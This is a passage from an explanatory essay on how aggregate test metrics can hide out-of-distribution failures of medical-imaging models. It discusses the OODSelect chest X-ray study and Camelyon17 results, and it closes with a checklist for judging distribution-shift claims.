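Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that a shortcut can help on average and still harm a large group of patients. They are answering a different reply to the critique, which holds that a correlation is not spurious if it still helps prediction across the whole test set. Their method, OODSelect, searches the test set for a group of images on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. It uses some models for the search and different ones to check the result.

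In one study, researchers trained 1,800 models on four datasets to detect whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality, then tested the models on MIMIC-CXR. The correlation between in-distribution and test accuracy was 0.86 across the whole test set, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets and was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so general difficulty does not explain the negative correlation. Models with better overall scores did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung's lining or an enlarged central chest.

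In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. This range describes average performance over a group, not the result for each patient. If models that are better overall lost 10 points on 20% of the images and did equally well on another 57%, their average over the combined 77% would still fall by 2.6 points. The group's size would therefore overstate how many patients those models would harm.

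Differences in labelling could also produce such a group without any shortcut. If MIMIC-CXR's labels follow different conventions from those of the training datasets, a model that learns the training conventions more precisely will disagree more often with the test labels. The researchers' check against general difficulty does not rule this out. A panel that relabelled a sample of the 55,000 images could distinguish the two explanations.

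On Camelyon17, Salaudeen's team found groups of patches for which the two scores had a correlation below −0.3. These groups made up about 25% of the patches at one held-out hospital and 40% at another. The team also reports that the two scores rise together over each full test set, which seems to contradict Miller's result, but the two teams used different standards. Salaudeen's team counts any correlation above 0.3 as accuracy on the line. A correlation of 0.3 explains only 9% of the variation, while most of Miller's lines explain more than 97%. The test hospitals also differed, since the held-out sets used by Salaudeen's team contain 129,838 and 146,722 patches, far more than the official test hospital supplies.

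### A checklist for reading a new result

1. Count the test hospitals and look for the score at each one. An average over five says little about a sixth if the scores range from 67% to 85%.
2. Look for an oracle trained at the test hospital. If ERM already matches it, the test cannot show that a special method repairs a shift.
3. Check that ERM had the same network, starting weights, augmentation, patient information and number of settings as the new method. Scores copied from older papers rarely meet this standard.
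4. Find out which data the researchers used to choose the settings and the stopping point. If they used the test hospital, the score is a rough upper limit on what the method could achieve.
5. Compare the methods hospital by hospital, and check how much the lead varies between seeds. A significance test across seeds covers only the hospitals in the study.
6. Look for a version of the method with its key ingredient disabled, such as one that receives random hospital labels. If most of the lead remains, something else caused it.
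7. Find out where the pretraining images came from. Slides from the test hospital count as a leak even if they had no labels.
8. Check whether the label means the same thing at every hospital and who assigned it.
9. Name a shortcut that a model could learn from the training hospitals, and check whether it fails at the test hospital. If it still works there, a high score does not show that the model ignores it.
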